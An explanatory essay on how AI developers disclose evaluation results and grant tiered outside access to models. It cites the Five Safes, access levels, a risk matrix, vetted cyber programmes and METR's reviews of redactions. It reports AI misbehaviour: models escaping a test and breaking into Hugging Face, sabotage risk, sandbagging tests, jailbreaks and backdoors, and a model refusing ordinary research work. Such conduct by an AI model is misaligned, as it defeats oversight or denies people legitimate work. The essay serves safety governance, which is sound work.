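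Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government would say which standards were affected, or whether the discoveries broke those standards or only weakened the assumptions behind them. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge how serious the weaknesses were. A hospital with old equipment, for example, couldn't tell which machines to replace first. Naming the algorithms would have helped the hospital, but it would also have shown hostile governments where to look.

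Anthropic had published a different attack on 30 November, a theoretical one on the new standards themselves. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), independent cryptographers said this attack wasn't practical. Readers could therefore suspect that the attack Anthropic withheld was worse. People online speculated that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks, and the price of Bitcoin plunged.

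Some of this confusion was avoidable. When the US National Security Agency (NSA) first warned about the withheld discoveries on 2 December, it didn't say whether they were connected to Anthropic's published research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the next day that they weren't, and the companies confirmed this on 5 December. The NSA could have said so in its first warning with almost no risk, since it was already urging people to adopt the new standards.

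The NCSC's confirmation was close to an attestation. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, calling the discovery "new" and "valid". He wouldn't identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. This was stronger evidence than the companies' word alone, but the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Martin doesn't explain how the NCSC checked the mathematics. The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, which is some evidence that it saw no emergency.

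The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was much more open about an alarming result that week. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

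Readers can judge from these numbers how reliable the model is. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, its chance of succeeding in all 12 runs would be less than 5%. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they don't show how many other networks the model could break into. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9 notes that the network had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Readers therefore can't work out how the public version would do against a well-defended company.

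They can judge the trend better. AISI had estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete an easier network with about 20 machines, and no model completed it until April 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded to the new result by calling on organisations to reassess their defences.

AISI could publish more than the two companies could because its network was artificial. An intruder who reads its report learns that the models are capable and cheap to run, but the success rate doesn't identify a particular target. In the cryptography case, naming the algorithm would have identified one.

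### A disclosure plan for a 100-question test

A hypothetical developer wants to know whether its new model can help people fix failed biology experiments. It has 100 private questions and has already given them to two groups of people. It completes this plan and files it with an independent body before testing the model.

| Item | In the public report, whatever the result | Shown only to the independent body |
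|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A person with an undergraduate biology degree, little money and little laboratory experience | The full scenario, including the steps that experts find hardest |
| Questions | 100, each with six options of which several may be right. The model answers them all | All the questions |
| Sample question | Why has baker's yeast stopped growing in a school laboratory? (One right answer is that the incubator is too hot.) It is easier than 70 of the other questions | The reasons for choosing this question |
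| Grading | Software gives a mark only for a fully correct set of options. Two biologists checked the key separately | The key and the biologists' disagreements |
| Model version | The version on sale, and the same version with its safeguards off | Results for earlier versions |
| Safeguards | The types in use, the number of refusals, and the hours spent trying to get around them | Every technique that worked |
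| Elicitation | The tools allowed, the time limit, one attempt per question, and the hours spent on improvements | The prompts and supporting software |
| Scores | The average, lowest and highest of ten runs, and a 95% confidence interval. No scores by subject | The result for each question |
| Human comparison | 20 biologists averaged 55% and 20 biology students 40%. All had eight hours, the internet but no AI, and a bonus for good scores | Individual scores without names |
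| Interpretation | If the whole interval is below 40%, the test is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. Otherwise the developer will run a laboratory trial | How the result affects the full scenario |
| Attestation | The body's statement on what it checked and whether it agrees | Nothing further |

The developer keeps its training data private. It omits per-subject scores because readers could combine them with other releases to recover information it meant to withhold.

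Suppose the model averages 28% with its safeguards off. The confidence interval is about 19% to 37%, entirely below the students' 40%, so the developer reports strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. The ten runs don't narrow the interval, because they all use the same 100 questions.

If the model averages 72%, the interval is about 63% to 81%. The developer fills in the same eleven rows, with the same sample question and omissions, and announces a laboratory trial. An intruder learns that the model is better than most biologists at this kind of problem, a risk the developer accepted when it wrote the plan.

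The developer could still make a reassuring result more likely by choosing easy questions for the people and hard ones for the model, or questions that have little to do with the threat. Only the independent body sees all 100 questions, so it should also say in its statement whether they are a fair test.

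## Giving outsiders access to a model in tiers

A public report covers only what the developer chose to test. An outsider who suspects that the tests missed something has to try the model, so the developer must decide who may use it, for what purpose, and how much of its inner workings they may see. Many statistical agencies use a framework called the Five Safes to make similar decisions about their confidential records.

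### Five questions about access

The UK's Office for National Statistics devised the Five Safes framework in 2003 to describe its secure research facility. Ritchie, in *The 'Five Safes'*, gives a question for each of the five controls. The last two columns apply them to the US Census Bureau's research data centres and to a frontier model.

| Control | Question | Research data centre | Frontier model |
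|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this use appropriate? | The Bureau approves a research project | The developer approves a question about the model |
| People | Can these users be trusted? | Researchers become temporary staff and swear to protect the records | Evaluators pass identity and security checks |
| Settings | Does the place of work prevent unauthorised use? | A secure site or, in some cases, a secure remote connection | An isolated computer system or a controlled interface |
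| Data | How much could the material itself give away? | Full records, far more detailed than the public file | The depth of access to the model |
| Outputs | Are the results safe to release? | Staff check results before they leave | A reviewer checks findings before they leave |

Researchers go through these controls roughly in order, starting with project approval. The process is a burden, especially for those who live far from a secure site, but it lets researchers use records the Bureau could never publish.

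Each control can be looser if the others are tighter. *Using the Five Safes*, a guide to the framework, compares three arrangements. Anyone can download a public-use file for any purpose, so all the protection has to be in the data. A researcher can download a more detailed file under a licence that restricts how they use and store it, but researchers can be careless, so the agency still removes a lot of detail. In a secure facility, researchers can analyse very detailed data because they can't copy it and because the agency also controls the projects, people and outputs.

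Suppose one approved researcher in 1,000 would try to misuse a set of records, and the secure setting stops nine such attempts in ten. The chance of successful misuse is then one in 10,000 per researcher. If the agency relaxes its vetting so that one approved researcher in 100 would try, the setting has to stop 99 attempts in 100 to keep the risk the same. This assumes the two controls fail independently. A skilled spy may be good at both passing the vetting and defeating the setting, which would make the true risk higher.

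Ritchie recommends first judging each control separately, assuming that the others can be made to work. Otherwise the answer to every question is "it depends", and specialists steer the discussion towards their own field. The agency then checks whether the five decisions are acceptable together. Ritchie also reports that best practice is to settle the people, project and setting first, and to reduce the detail in the data only if those controls aren't enough. An AI developer that offers every outsider the same shallow access, whatever their question, reverses this order by restricting detail before considering the other controls.

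The framework doesn't determine how much safety is enough. Ritchie thinks governments have often tried to minimise the risk to themselves instead of maximising the benefit to the public. An overcautious developer could likewise use the five questions to refuse everyone.

Unlike data, a model can act. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model reached a real software project. The setting therefore has to contain the model as well as the researcher.

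### What each depth of access reveals

An evaluator without pre-release access can test only the released product. The product's safeguards may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may keep the evaluator from repeating a test often enough to get a reliable score. Charnock and colleagues describe three deeper kinds of access.

With black-box access, evaluators send the model prompts and read its outputs. They may still get much more than a customer does, including the model's written reasoning, versions saved during training, a switch that turns off the safety filters, and a "helpful-only" version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. These let them tell whether a model scored low because it couldn't do the task or because it refused. But nobody can try every prompt, so an evaluator who doesn't find a dangerous capability has only weak evidence that it is absent.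 Black-box tests are also unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

Grey-box access also lets evaluators see some of the model's internal values and train it further on their own examples. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time. An evaluator who asks 100 times still has a 13% chance of never seeing it (0.98^100). If the answer is short, an evaluator who can see log-probabilities could read the 2% from a single query. Further training can also bring out abilities that prompting misses. But log-probabilities can reveal the model's size and design, and an evaluator's leaked notes on how to get past the safeguards would help an intruder.

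White-box access lets evaluators read and change all of a model's internal values, train it towards any goal they choose, and examine its safety filters directly. They can look for internal signs that the model is lying, or alter its values to uncover behaviour that prompting did not reveal. This access also exposes the most to a thief, who might reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. Developers can reduce the risk by providing these tools through an interface, so that the weights stay on their own servers.

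Depth of access to a model is an imperfect analogue of detail in a data file. A more detailed file is generally more hazardous, but a helpful-only model can be dangerous even when the user sees only its outputs. Charnock and colleagues' example of misuse, an evaluator who gets help with a cyberattack, requires only black-box access. Deeper access mainly endangers the developer's secrets, although the public would also be at risk if the weights leaked. A developer that controlled only the depth of access could be too generous to someone asking for a helpful-only model and too strict with someone who wanted to study how the model does arithmetic.

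### Levels AL1 to AL3 and the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues consider two other aspects of access, information and time. The information covers the model's training data, how the developer deploys it, the developer's own tests, and the safeguards. Access to each kind can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For the developer's own tests, the minimum could be a yes-or-no statement, like the one OpenAI once gave METR confirming that METR's findings didn't contradict its internal results. Comprehensive disclosure would include the full reports and transcripts.

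Evaluators' time, information and level of model access affect one another. Evaluators who have only a week get little use out of documents they can't finish reading. Access to log-probabilities can make up for some of the limited time because evaluators need to repeat each test fewer times. But none of the three can fully replace another. An evaluator who has all the training data but only black-box access to the model may still miss a backdoor.

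Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including a helpful-only version, written reasoning and control of the filters | Topics left out of the training data, the model's standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests, and how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 working days | "Best practice" |
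| AL2 | Grey-box, including further training and log-probabilities | Detailed test methods and the settings used in the product | At least 20 working days | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | The make-up of the training data, full internal reports, and the exact thresholds of the safety filters | More than 20 working days | "More innovative" |

They suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a big jump in capabilities, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

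The last column is Charnock and colleagues' reading of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which commits the companies that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code allows for three standards but doesn't specify what access each requires. They infer AL1 partly from another clause, which says that evaluators who monitor a model after its release must get the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its written reasoning. They argue that evaluators should get the same access before release, because the security risks and costs are similar.

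That inference is reasonable, but a company could dispute it, and Charnock and colleagues accept that the Code is open to interpretation. The 20-day figure is better supported because the Code gives it for most evaluations. But "best practice" is a generous description of what companies do. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 days, and some evaluators had got a week or less. They also found no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. They think companies could offer AL2 now, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain.

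### The access-risk matrix

A developer that wants to grant deeper access also needs to know what could go wrong. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew up a matrix of the risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and distinguish seven risks:

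- **Theft:** someone obtains a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by training another model on its outputs.
- **Reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one.
- **Manipulation:** someone alters the model itself, for example by adding a backdoor.
- **Jailbreak:** someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model.
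- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material gets out by mistake.
- **Stolen credentials:** an intruder uses an evaluator's login.
- **Lingering access:** an evaluator's access continues after it should have ended.

The matrix has an eighth column for weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, which the authors treat as a possible result of the other seven. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that type of access. A medium rating means the access clearly helps, and a low rating means it helps only a little or indirectly.

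| Type of access | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Jailbreak | Theft, weaponisation, stolen credentials, lingering access | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak, weaponisation, stolen credentials | None |
| Changing the model's internals | Manipulation, jailbreak, weaponisation, lingering access | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials | None |
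| Configuration, such as standing instructions | None | Jailbreak, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, lingering access | Manipulation |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, stolen credentials | Jailbreak |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak, stolen credentials | Manipulation, weaponisation |
| Tools and outside connections | Lingering access | Jailbreak | None |
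| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, lingering access | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that being able to change a model's internals is the riskiest type of access, and their ratings support this. They also say that prompts and evaluation data carry the lowest overall risk, but configuration looks safer than either in their ratings because it has no high rating.

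The ratings are expert judgements, and some of the threats are still hypothetical. The best real example comes from Meta, which gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had vetted the people but could not control the setting once they had the file.

The matrix is most useful for choosing precautions. If a test requires reading the model's internals, the high rating for theft suggests using a system from which nobody can export files. If a test involves outside connections, the developer should make logins expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues also recommend contracts that require evaluators to report a dangerous capability within a set number of hours.

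The table is less useful for judging misuse, because its row for prompts doesn't distinguish a model with its safeguards on from a helpful-only version. Hurel and colleagues also borrow the labels AL1 to AL3 but change what they cover. They put the model's full written reasoning and its standing instructions in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. An evaluator whose contract promises "AL1" should ask for a list of the access it includes.

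Google, one of the companies that decide how much access evaluators get, paid for the project. The funding doesn't seem to have made Hurel and colleagues hostile to access, since they argue for more outside evaluation and oppose blanket restrictions. But the matrix shows how access might harm a developer and not what a shallow test might miss, so a developer could easily use it on its own to justify refusing access.

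### Vetted access in late 2026

The largest experiments with tiers are in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI responded to similar risks by trying to reach more defenders and verifying their identities. It added tiers to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had launched in February.

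That programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers. OpenAI describes them roughly as follows:

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Approved individuals aged 18 or over, and approved organisations | Approved businesses, with rare exceptions for individuals |
| Intended work | Reviewing code, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks | Authorised attacks on one's own systems, and research into new flaws |
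| What it unlocks | Fewer refusals from some general models, but usually not from the newest | Fewer refusals from the newest general models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model |

Individuals who apply for Blue must verify their identity, have a paid account and log in with a physical security key, according to an earlier version of OpenAI's guidance. Users in both tiers may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they can't resell their access. Paying OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval. Approved users still get the ordinary safeguards unless they switch Daybreak on.

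The tiers differ widely in how often they answer requests for offensive work, such as getting around a login. In a test reported in it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of these requests with its ordinary safeguards and about 2% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older specialised model, answered 57.3%. Daybreak Blue therefore gives users almost no extra help with attacks, which is presumably why OpenAI is willing to approve individuals for it.

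In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which even Red customers need separate approval to use. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to build working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI first gave this model, its most dangerous, to a small group of Red customers and planned to admit the rest over the following weeks.

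Its competitors run similar programmes. Anthropic's Glasswing gives vetted users capabilities that its public models might block, and Google's Fairwind offers vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its cybersecurity restrictions.

OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Cyber more closely than its other models. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) describes more frequent checks with OpenAI when a user makes a high-risk request, and monitoring for signs that the model is breaking rules. OpenAI also trained the model on a simulation of the incident in which its models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so that it would learn to leave forbidden systems alone. This training is meant to contain the model through its own behaviour, and it would be unwise to rely on it without an isolated setting as well.

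Monitoring also has drawbacks for the people being monitored. In late October OpenAI told some Blue users that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing it. Security researchers objected that their work could be used to train a competitor to their businesses. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, told CyberScoop that users could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse. An evaluator has more reason to worry than most customers, because a developer that reads the evaluator's prompts also learns the test questions.

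These programmes lack a large part of the Five Safes, because they control projects, people and settings but let customers take away the results, including working attacks. They are also designed to let people use a model, which doesn't necessarily help anyone who wants to study it. A security company with Daybreak Red can look for flaws in its own network, but it doesn't get the model's internal values or OpenAI's test reports.

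### Secure enclaves

An evaluator may want to keep its questions from the developer, while the developer wants to keep its weights from the evaluator. Both could be satisfied by a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The developer would put in the model, the evaluator would put in the questions, and only the agreed results would come out. This would also help keep holdout tests secret.

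Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to become easier to run and more efficient at large computations before companies can rely on them at scale. Enclaves also still require every party to be online at the same time. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves to protect against theft and accidental exposure, but their matrix also includes side-channel attacks on computing infrastructure, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses.

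An enclave also doesn't make a model's answers harmless. If a helpful-only model explains how to attack a power station, the enclave protects the weights, but the evaluator reads the explanation. Somebody still has to decide which results may leave the enclave.

An ordinary interface on the developer's servers is enough for many tests. The evaluator has to trust the developer not to read the test questions and to provide the model it promised.

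### Who gets left out

Vetting favours established institutions. A company with a security department can meet OpenAI's conditions for Daybreak Red, while an independent researcher can't apply. Hurel and colleagues quote a warning that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". A developer may also find it easiest to approve the researchers who are least likely to embarrass it.

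OpenAI partly addresses this concern by opening Daybreak Blue to individuals and, in *Daybreak*, offering defenders $1 billion of credits. The credits help people who can't afford the model but not people whom OpenAI won't approve. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) suggests that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, should define the tiers and govern access to them. That would address the conflict of interest, although a government institute might also prefer applicants it already knows.

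Following the Five Safes, a developer that can't thoroughly check an unknown researcher's background could offer a tighter setting, such as supervised work on the developer's premises. This is less convenient for the researcher than a login, but much better than being refused access.

Tiers can also deter the people who build tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses a proposal from NTI|bio, a biosecurity organisation, to match the checks on users to a biological AI tool's risk and the kind of access they want. The lowest-risk tools would need no checks. The reviewer, an academic at the University of Virginia who serves on promotion committees, likes the proposal but points out that these committees reward scientists for publishing code and weights openly, and that most would give little credit for running a controlled service. Such a service also costs money to maintain.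 Funders could cover that cost, but universities would have to change what they reward.

### Days to do a month's work

Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less to test the models before release. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design a new test or repeat one that went wrong. A low score may therefore mean only that they ran out of time.

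Developers reply that longer evaluations delay releases and take up staff time. They may also still be changing the model, so a version they hand over 20 working days early could differ from the one they sell. That justifies a short second test of the final version, but not skipping the long one. Evaluators could spend most of the 20 days on a nearly finished model and then check whether the important results still hold for the final version.

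Deeper access also saves some time, and developers can let evaluators continue testing after release. But one of the main reasons to test a model is to improve the decision about whether to release it, and results that arrive after release can't affect that decision.

### The gap between insiders and outsiders

Employees of an AI company can often use models that nobody outside has. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, calls the difference a "model access gap" and lists five causes, starting with those its author expects to matter most:

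1. The company never releases its best model.
2. It releases the model months after its own staff start using it.
3. The public version has safeguards that block legitimate work.
4. Outsiders can't afford to use the model as much as the staff do.
5. Only the staff can train it further for particular tasks.

When the author wrote, the strongest models weren't for sale. Companies have since released much stronger models, but they still have better ones they haven't released.

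A fixed delay in access could put outsiders at a greater disadvantage as AI speeds up research. The essay uses a forecast in which the best models of February 2029 make software research 84 times as productive, while models three months older make it 9 times as productive. Outsiders who were three months behind would get about a ninth of the benefit. I wouldn't put much weight on these figures, and the author expects them to overstate the gap because many outsiders work on problems where AI helps less. But the reasoning holds as long as progress keeps accelerating. Statistical agencies have less of this problem, because 2010 census data are as useful to a researcher who gets them three months late as they were to the Census Bureau's staff.

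The author wants trusted outside groups to have the same models as the company's staff. Each extra user could steal or leak them, but one reply in the discussion below the essay says the risk needn't rise much if there were about a fifth as many outsiders as employees with access. Companies will also want to protect their models from their own employees, and the same protections would make admitting outsiders safer. Both points are fair if the outsiders are as well vetted as the staff and work in an equally secure setting, which a small research group might struggle to arrange by itself.

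Researchers in the discussion complained that Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, was already refusing some of their ordinary work because of its safeguards. A METR employee wrote that always having to work under these safeguards would badly limit METR's ability to measure how well the model could do AI research. OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions for its evaluation, so developers can choose to close this part of the gap.

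The participants disagreed about whether evaluators should announce what access they have. Some feared that an announcement would attract spies, or bring the company so many requests that it became less generous with access. Others thought that safety groups were making the companies' arguments for them. The case for disclosure is much stronger when an organisation publishes an evaluation, because readers can't judge a reassuring result without knowing how much access the evaluator had. A line such as "AL1, 20 working days, safeguards off" would give readers most of what they need and be of little use to a spy.

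### Three applicants

A hypothetical developer plans to release a model in three months and receives three applications for access to it. A doctoral student wants to know how often the model refuses harmless questions from biology students. An evaluation company wants to know whether the model can break into a small business's network without human help. A university team wants to know whether the model deliberately does badly on some tests.

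| | Student | Evaluation company | University team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 500 harmless biology questions | An attack on an artificial network | Mathematics problems, some with a stated reason to fail |
| People | An ordinary account holder | Named staff who pass security checks | Named staff who pass security checks |
| Setting | The student's own computer | Isolated machines with no route to the internet, and logins that expire on the last day | The developer's servers, from which nobody can export the weights |
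| Depth of access | Black-box, with safeguards on | Black-box, helpful-only, with written reasoning (AL1) | White-box tools for reading and changing internal values, with safeguards on (part of AL3) |
| Time | From the day of release | 20 working days before release | 60 working days, starting before release |
| Outputs | No review | Scores leave after a review, and working attacks stay inside | Statistics leave after a check for details of the model's design |

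The student is studying the model's ordinary safeguards, so they don't need a special version. Vetting them would waste time, but some free use of the model would help.

The company has shallower access than the university team but needs the stricter setting, because it is working with a model that will attack whatever it can reach and whose answers could help an intruder. The university team's mathematics problems are harmless. The team's access mostly endangers the developer's trade secrets, and the weights should stay on the developer's servers because of the matrix's high rating for theft.

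If the company can't isolate its machines, the developer should move the test to its own isolated machines and keep the helpful-only version, because turning the safeguards back on would make the test mostly measure refusals. If the university team has only two weeks, the developer can't make up for that by sending more documents, because the team wouldn't have time to read them.

A year later the student applies again, this time to test whether the helpful-only version gives beginners useful advice about growing viruses. The student has no security clearance, and no institution will vouch for them. The developer could offer a supervised room, a set of prompts agreed in advance, and a biologist who reads the answers before the student does. If the student asked for the same model just to explore it, the developer should refuse, because there would be no project to approve.

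## Checking what leaves, and who can overrule a refusal

A researcher in a secure data centre can't take a table of results home until a staff member approves it. An outside evaluator who tests a model on a developer's system faces a similar check, but the person who approves the findings may work for the company the evaluator is criticising.

### How data centres check results

Green and Ritchie (2023) note in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* that nobody checks results produced from a downloaded file, but that staff in a secure facility review every result by hand.

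They can do this with fixed rules, for example that every cell in a table must cover at least ten people. A rule like this is quick to apply, and researchers know in advance what will pass. But it blocks some safe tables and passes some that reveal personal information. Suppose a table shows that 4 of the 5,000 people in a national survey commute by boat. The rule blocks it, although hardly any reader could work out who the four are. Another table shows that all 12 nurses at a rural clinic earn between $60,000 and $65,000. The rule passes it, although anyone who knows a nurse there can now tell roughly what that nurse earns.

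The alternative is to judge each case on its merits. The checker treats ten as a starting point, considers the researcher's arguments for an exception, and may refuse a table that satisfies the rule. Green and Ritchie describe a broader shift in data governance towards principles like this, which set the outcome and let the methods change without a new law. The drawback is that checkers need to understand both the statistics and the data, and two checkers may disagree. A checker who is unsure will probably refuse, because checkers don't get into trouble for withholding a table.

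Even a good checker's refusals can be mostly wrong. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 results would expose someone, and a checker catches nine of them but also refuses one in 20 of the harmless ones. It lets through only one dangerous result, but it refuses about 50 harmless ones, so roughly 85% of its refusals are mistakes. Researchers therefore need a chance to explain or rework a result. Training researchers also helps. When other statisticians proposed restricting the output of systems that run researchers' programs remotely, Ritchie replied that the problem was the researchers, not the output.

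Disclosure carries penalties, but a checker who refuses a harmless table faces nothing comparable. Outside researchers at the US Census Bureau's centres face the same penalties for a breach as its staff, up to five years in prison. A facility can also end a researcher's access.

### Checking an evaluator's findings

Fixed rules for releasing AI evaluation results might forbid naming a pathogen, quoting a prompt that got past the safeguards, or reporting a score based on fewer than 20 questions. Such rules would catch many slips with little effort, but they would also block the harmless sentence "the model refused every question about smallpox" and allow "the model's advice improved most when testers asked it to find the errors in its own plan", which names nothing dangerous but gives an intruder a technique. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the text as well, and a virologist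 may not recognise a useful hint about jailbreaks.

Staff can also disclose findings in conversation. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff about calendar entries shown on screens outside meeting rooms, poor soundproofing, and forecasts on public prediction markets on topics they may have inside knowledge of. Even confirming that METR has no access to something can reveal information by elimination. Staff must base any comments about AI companies on public information and should avoid sweeping judgements about them. These rules protect developers' secrets, but they also stop some of the people who know most about a company's safety from speaking freely about it.

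### Hazard, trade secrets and embarrassment

Suppose an evaluator wants to publish three facts about a developer's safety filter: it missed 30 of 100 dangerous requests, it failed whenever a request was in a particular format, and the developer had trained it with an unusual method. Publishing the format would endanger the public, because an intruder could use it immediately. The training method may be a trade secret. The 30% failure rate is mainly embarrassing. The developer might want to remove all three facts and could describe each as a security matter.

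A developer and an evaluator can separate the grounds by asking different questions:

- For hazard, could an intruder do more harm with this detail than without it?
- For a trade secret, could a competitor use it to build a better product?
- For embarrassment, would the developer have published the same fact if it had been flattering? A company that would advertise a failure rate of 1% has no good reason to hide one of 30%.

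Even advocates of outside testing can fail to separate these grounds. In discussing security risks, Charnock and colleagues list leaks that would help attackers alongside damage to a company's reputation if worrying behaviour became public. Both are risks to the company, but one reason for having evaluators is to find out about worrying behaviour.

The grounds for refusing release also call for different treatment. A hazardous detail should reach as few people as possible. A trade secret can go to a regulator or auditor who promises confidentiality, and a summary is often enough for everyone else. Potential embarrassment to a developer justifies only giving it a chance to correct mistakes before publication.

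### The AEF-1 standard and SecureBio's rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It covers access, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's control over its own analysis, openness about methods, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio helped write it and has explained how it applies the standard.

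SecureBio shows its report to the developer before publication, and the developer can point out confidential business information for redaction. SecureBio controls the analysis and writing, and developers have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings".

It accepts two grounds for withholding material, which are that the material is protected intellectual property or that it is hazardous. SecureBio judges whether material is hazardous by checking whether it falls within the existing BioTIER refusal set, by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both. Whenever SecureBio redacts something, it must also say whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

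That last duty takes little effort and gives readers useful information. They can safely ignore a missing prompt if the conclusion doesn't depend on it, but they know to look for a second opinion if the conclusion rests mainly on a test that the evaluator can't describe.

SecureBio's rules are weaker on trade secrets than on hazards. The hazard test refers to something outside SecureBio, but SecureBio names no comparable check on a developer's claim that a passage is confidential. Its published rules also don't include an appeal. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that the developer can't quote its findings out of context. It charges some companies for the cost of its work, but discloses this and never lets payment depend on the results.

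### What METR found behind the redactions

Anthropic has allowed METR to read unredacted text and comment publicly on the redactions. It first did so for a 2025 report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether it had struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

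The redactions were small, and METR found them justified on balance. They covered details such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ between generations. But some of the redacted details mattered to METR's conclusions, including an estimate of how much more computing went into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR asked for a summary. Anthropic kept the estimate secret but added a note telling readers that it had shared one with METR.

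Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic attributed four of them to intellectual property, but one of the four contained none and was only commercially sensitive. The fifth was for public safety, though METR thought "public safety and operational security" would have described it better. METR judged that publishing any of the five would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding, but that part of one redacted passage could be published with little downside.

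The marked redactions gave readers no sign of another gap. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR didn't assess whether those answers belonged in the report. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that an automated scan of the model's training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic staff had done a basic check of the unscanned tasks and found them no more worrying than the others, which considerably reassured METR. In another, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in a test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed.

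A third review supports the same point more strongly because it had no redactions to assess. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five didn't at first choose the lowest option, a chance below 50% within three months, so Anthropic followed up with them. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR called the claim inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

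Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed that review but did neither. METR wants to remove the veto from future agreements. No company could veto METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI, but any of them could have left the project silently before approving the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected how readily it challenged redactions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

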